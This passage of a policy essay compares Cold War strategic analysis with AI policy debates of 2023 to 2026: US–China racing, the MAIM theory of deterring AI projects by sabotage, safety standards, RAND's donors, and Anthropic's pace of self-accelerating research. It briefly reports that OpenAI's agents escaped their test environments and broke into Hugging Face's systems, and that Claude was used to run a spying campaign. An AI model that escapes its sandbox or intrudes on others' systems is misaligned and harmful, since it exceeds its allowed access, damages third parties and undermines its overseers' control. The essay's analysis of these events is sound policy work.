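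Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China's aims conflict with American ones, that China would cheat on any agreement to limit AI, and that the United States can stay ahead only by going as fast as possible. One of their examples is a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude to run most of a spying campaign against about thirty targets in 2025. About four of the intrusions succeeded. The campaign is good evidence that China will use AI against its rivals, but little evidence of a Chinese sprint to develop it, since the spies were using an American model.

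Dodge and Hochberg also want to keep advanced chips from China, which makes their argument for speed weaker than they think. If the restrictions work, the United States has less need to hurry. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing capacity of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. It could use some of that advantage for safety work and still keep up. He admits that the lead would matter little if China could steal the finished models, and he wants to use the extra time to protect them.

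He also gives evidence about *D*. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of improper activity by its agents. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so Parrack thinks a steadier pace might be no slower overall. These failures make it harder to treat *D* as small, though nobody has shown that haste caused them.

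So far, AI experts have fulfilled Belfield's prediction only in part. Anthropic, known for its concern with safety, has called for tighter controls to protect the American lead in computing, while supporting talks with China on safety. But the Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to use international coordination to "pace" AI research done by AI. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also called for a slower pace, whereas RAND's analysts made no such request in 1961.

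### What stays hidden

| Question | Missile estimates, 1957 to 1960 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What can the rival's technology do? | Radar tracked test flights | Anyone can test an open model, but not an unreleased one |
| How much does he have? | Spy planes covered part of the country | Satellites, sales and customs records cover most large sites, but rented and smuggled chips are harder to trace |
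| What does he intend? | Analysts guessed from doctrine and Khrushchev's boasts | Plans and company papers are public, but leaders' private decisions are not |

The first row has changed the most. The estimators of 1957 had no Soviet missile to examine. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026 for its ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. But the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would leave American analysts with much less to test.

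James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects that even good figures may not answer the question. In earlier arms races an analyst could count battleships or missiles, but AI has so many statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that a careful selection can support almost any story. A hawk can cite the 2.7 percent lead in Arena scores and a critic can cite the 7 percent at Horinger, because both figures are sound but measure different things.

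Researchers also know much less about how China uses its chips than about how many it has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot learn this without requiring companies that sell computing power to identify their customers. Outsiders learned some details of DeepSeek's hardware only through a leaked transcript of remarks by the company's founder.

Dodge and Hochberg go further, arguing that inspectors could not verify any limit on AI because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. The Horinger estimate shows that they are too pessimistic about verifying limits on hardware, but they are right about limits on use. The Soviets could not deploy a large missile force without building bases that a satellite could photograph, whereas a Chinese company could switch chips it already has to a secret project without changing anything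 visible from above.

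## AI policy experts, their theories and their institutions, 2023 to 2026

AI policy experts can judge China's strength correctly and still do harm. Critics have accused them of giving governments a dangerous theory of how to treat a rival, lowering the standards that risky machines have to meet, and helping to build the technology they warn about. Most of the harm these critics describe is predicted, but several of the decisions they object to are already documented.

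### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published a deterrence theory for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They named the theory after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the situation in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first.

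Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the reasoning for critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, could invent weapons so quickly that it might overpower even nuclear-armed rivals, and those rivals could not trust its promises. The most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. Rivals would want to stop a recursion before it finished, and they could, because it needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily and because most AI companies have weak security. If both governments understand this, neither has much to gain by starting a recursion.

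The attacks would begin with small acts, such as secretly interfering with a training run, and could end with missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Under MAIM, governments would also tell each other what they would attack, allow inspections, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals feel threatened.

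MAIM borrows less from the Cold War than its name suggests. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, argues that it "inverts the true logic" of MAD. Nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM relies on first strikes. Wohlstetter wanted forces that could survive an attack, but MAIM depends on AI projects being unable to survive one. The ABM Treaty is a closer model, since it deliberately left both countries exposed. But it mainly exposed cities, which cannot attack anyone. A data centre where AI was building better AI would be both the exposed target and the weapon, so a government that protected it might be defending itself or preparing to dominate everyone else.

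In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compared the two kinds of deterrence point by point. The table gives four of their objections to MAIM, with replies from its defenders.

| Nuclear deterrence | Objection to MAIM | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is a clear line | AI improves gradually, so no single step is obviously too far | A recursion is a usable line, and vague lines can also deter |
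| Each side can see an attack coming | Developers may hide or scatter their projects | Leading projects still need huge data centres |
| Each side knows who attacked it | An attacker could use AI to disguise itself | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can identify the saboteur |
| Retaliation is almost certain to work | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild | Protection against sabotage is expensive and slows a project down |

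Detection is the hardest of these problems. Jason Ross Arnold pointed out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a country's chips and data centres may not show how close it is to superintelligence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less hardware than competing American models. A government could also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

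Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the rival is running a recursion, and that spies would detect a real one 90 percent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there was none. In 1,000 such cases, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so the chance that an alarm was correct would be 32 percent. A government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about two times in three.

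Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence, since poor intelligence would frighten governments with or without the theory. That is true, but a government that adopts MAIM also commits itself to acting on intelligence that may be wrong. If the United States had promised in 1960 to destroy any Soviet missile force that grew too large, the Air Force's estimate would have been a reason to attack the Soviet Union, which had only four launchers.

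Inspections would reduce such errors, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI work, found this part of the plan circular. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage is supposed to make governments accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. MIRI also thinks a recursion is too late to draw the line, since ordinary improvements in AI programming lead up to it by small steps. It would draw the line at making advanced chips or amassing them, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

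Their advice on escalation resembles American thinking about North Vietnam in 1965. They suggest that governments "apply escalating interventions to communicate rising discomfort", and say that early attacks can show a rival that he has crossed a line. American officials expected Hanoi to understand the bombing this way, but it did not. In Schelling's terms this would be compellence, which works only if the rival also believes the attacks will end if he stops.

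MAIM has one advantage over Rolling Thunder: the saboteur tries to wreck the project itself, and Pape found that destroying an opponent's means worked better than gradually increasing the harm done to him. But the saboteur would have to wreck most of the project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In exercises where teams played the United States and China, the two sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued their projects more slowly.

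The more a country stands to gain from superintelligence, the more effective the sabotage has to be. A country will keep trying to build it if *s* × *G* is greater than *C*, where *s* is its chance of succeeding despite sabotage, *G* is the value of success and *C* is the further cost of trying, including damage from attacks. If *C* is 50 and *G* is 100, saboteurs have to push *s* below 50 percent. If *G* is 1,000, they have to push it below 5 percent. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, says that superintelligence could let one country dominate all the others. On that assumption, the sabotage would have to be almost perfect.

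Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a rival who can't be deterred, because it forces him to spend money on protection and because ignoring repeated warnings confirms that his intentions are hostile. But he might also ignore them because he fears coming second.

So far the harm is hypothetical. The Center for AI Safety has urged policymakers to put the strategy into action, but Mazarr sees no sign that the American or Chinese government thinks this way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race and a system of threatened sabotage would each raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but it does not settle which would raise it more.

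Mazarr instead wants the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their infrastructure and societies harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry more resilient, which is much closer to Wohlstetter's idea. Resilience suits a world in which AI improves unevenly over many years, as Mazarr expects. But if one country could leap ahead within months, resilience could make its AI project impossible to stop, which is the danger MAIM is meant to prevent.

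### How safe is safe enough

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and safety organisations are weakening the standards that engineers developed for nuclear and defence systems.

They start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr separated the job of experts, who estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, from that of society, which decides through its representatives how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the routine risks of living, and a much lower target for designers.

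Engineers then turn the accepted risk into a requirement. On one common scale, an emergency shut-off at the lowest level may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level between 0.001 and 0.01 percent. If a plant needs its shut-off ten times a year, the worst system allowed at the lowest level will fail about once a year, and the worst allowed at the highest level about once in a thousand years. The builders have to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that this system is safe enough for this use.

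Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have kept these words and changed their meaning. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, uses a safety case to help set a safety target, when the target should be set first. Other developers propose to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a probability. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to judging models for military use by general tests, because a model that solves puzzles well may still be bad at choosing targets. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify each type of aircraft against specific requirements. Khlaaf and Myers West believe officials accept the weaker standards for fear of losing an AI race to China.

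The complaint about evidence is well founded, and some safety researchers share it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a February risk report by Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. But METR is part of the AI safety field, so people in that field are also trying to raise the standard of evidence.

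Khlaaf and Myers West have less evidence that military standards have already fallen. Their main example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to work out how to evaluate AI models for defence. It tested general capabilities instead of following the usual safety procedures, and the Pentagon then replaced it with a unit for rapid experiments. This change of method could let unsafe systems through, but Khlaaf and Myers West do not connect it with an accident, and their warnings about unlawful targeting and hacked weapons are predictions.

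It is also doubtful that safety researchers caused the change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped their bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. xAI and Mistral, which both got failing grades for safety in the index, were also seeking defence contracts. Since companies that talk a great deal about safety and companies that do little about it were all open to military work, money and politics probably explain more than vocabulary does. The institute is a safety organisation, and its reviewers listed the move into military work as a growing source of harm.

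The Cold War was also less careful than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Starr's limits were for power stations. The government kept its nuclear war plans secret, so the public could not debate how many deaths to accept. Before 1962, the American nuclear weapons with allied crews in Europe had no coded locks. Democratic control of risk is a good standard for military AI, but it would be new to much of American defence.

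They are too quick to call the dangers of autonomous AI speculative, given the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026. They prefer a method in which engineers state a system's use, set a limit and prove that the system meets it. This would work well for software that identifies targets. It is harder to apply to a general model, because nobody can list its future uses and any failure rate might be as much of a guess as Kahn's casualty figures.

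### RAND and the privately funded advisers

RAND is again advising the US government about a dangerous technology, now partly with money from philanthropists. Its clearest influence was on President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft the reporting rules, and that Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, had given RAND more than $15 million that year. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, said that government departments had asked for its analyses.

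This is fairly good evidence of influence by the tests that historians can apply to the Vietnam advice, because the experts' advice came before the order and appeared in its text. Biden might have included such rules anyway, since the leading companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 to test their models and share information about risks. The influence was also short-lived, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

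Politico reported that Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Critics feared that these advisers would draw attention away from present harms, such as biased software, and favour rules that suited the largest companies. The funding and the jobs are documented, but this does not show that the advisers changed any law. Congress has few technical staff of its own, so without them its members might have relied more on lobbyists.

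RAND generally responds to concerns about its donors by naming them. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND produced with the University of Pennsylvania, lists Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn among the donors to RAND's work on AGI, and states that donors have no influence over findings. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, so he has helped fund both the study of the race and one of the companies in it.

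The collection gives some support to RAND's answer. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could make war less likely by shortening the period in which governments are unsure what their rivals have. Miles Brundage argues that the speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. RAND's analysts in the 1950s disagreed about much less, since nearly all of them believed the Soviet Union wanted to attack.

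A donor can influence research by choosing which questions to fund, even without influencing any finding. Funding studies of an AGI race will produce experts on an AGI race, whatever they conclude about it. The choice of question also shaped Leon Gouré's findings about the Viet Cong.

RAND has also returned to the prisoner's dilemma, in a study that modelled the American and Chinese choice between speeding up and slowing down AI development. The study described its model as "mathematically neutral". The answer depends on how much each government thinks it would gain by being first and how much it fears an accident. The user has to supply those values, as in the Cold War version, but this is explicit in the new study.

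### Safety researchers inside the companies

Unlike RAND's strategists, who recommended missiles but did not manufacture them, AI safety researchers founded one of the leading AI companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, though personal conflicts also played a part. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. By November 2026 the company had more than 5,000 employees and a market value of more than $1 trillion.

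Anthropic argues that it should build the most advanced models because others will build them anyway, and it is better to have careful people among the leaders. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants "a race to the top on safety", in which it shows that careful work can succeed commercially and competitors have to match it. The argument that others will build the technology anyway also appeared in RAND's study of the hydrogen bomb.

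Some of Anthropic's former allies now publicly criticize the company. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while the company "races to build it first", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), four of Anthropic's founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed an earlier CAIS statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

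The signatories include MIRI's president, Nate Soares, who wants to halt such work, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. They can't all object to Anthropic for the same reasons, so the length of the list is weak evidence for any one charge. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports CAIS's charges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its promises to pause on its own, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The second charge refers to a change in Anthropic's safety policy in February 2026. Anthropic says that it remains true to its founding vision.

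The argument for dropping such promises is that a company pausing alone would fall behind its competitors without reducing the overall risk much. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* calls the result a "vicious cycle", in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them again. Each company may be reasoning correctly about its own position, as the two countries do in the prisoner's dilemma.

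Outside evidence about Anthropic's speed came two weeks before the statement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a team from METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI, which on a simple reading would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

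The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's releases, but outsiders have to take the conclusion on trust, as the public had to take Eisenhower's during the missile gap controversy.

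Anthropic had also described the speed-up less fully in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. In a private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company suspected that this estimate was too high, but thought the true figure might be above two. The two versions are consistent, but readers of the public one could not tell how close the estimate was to two.

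The consequences of the speed-up are less certain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away and that this would probably go very badly. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, but its evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

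Some evidence supports the race to the top. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, and it came first in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, though MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that its grade was only a C+. Nobody can say how fast or how carefully its rivals would have worked without it. But if Anthropic has enough influence to make its rivals safer, it probably has enough to speed them up too. The company and the researchers who join it have to consider both effects. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September over safety and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters.

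### What happens without preparation

The argument for preparing experts in advance is that governments would otherwise rely on AI companies, soldiers or improvisation by officials. AI companies know most about their own models, but they profit from selling them. Mistral, itself an AI company, told Axios that it saw a danger in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Soldiers know how to use weapons, but the Strategic Air Command's first plan for nuclear war consisted mainly of destroying cities. Officials could also improvise, as President Johnson did after the reports from the Gulf of Tonkin.

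A crisis often leaves no time to start learning. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine overturned American presidents' plans. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM would fail, but they are glad that its authors raised the subject while "things are relatively quiet".

The debate over MAIM supports them. Within about six months of its publication, researchers at RAND, MIRI and elsewhere had found its main weaknesses, and its defenders had answered in print. Nobody had attacked a data centre by then. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published Arnold's criticism. Robert Johnson's group had found the flaw in Rostow's bombing plan even faster, but it worked in secret, and officials could ignore its findings without explaining why.

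METR's reviews are a more direct example, because they changed what the public knew. Without people who had spent years learning to measure AI progress, the only account of the speed-up at Anthropic would have been the company's own. But METR could do the work only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence METR could publish.
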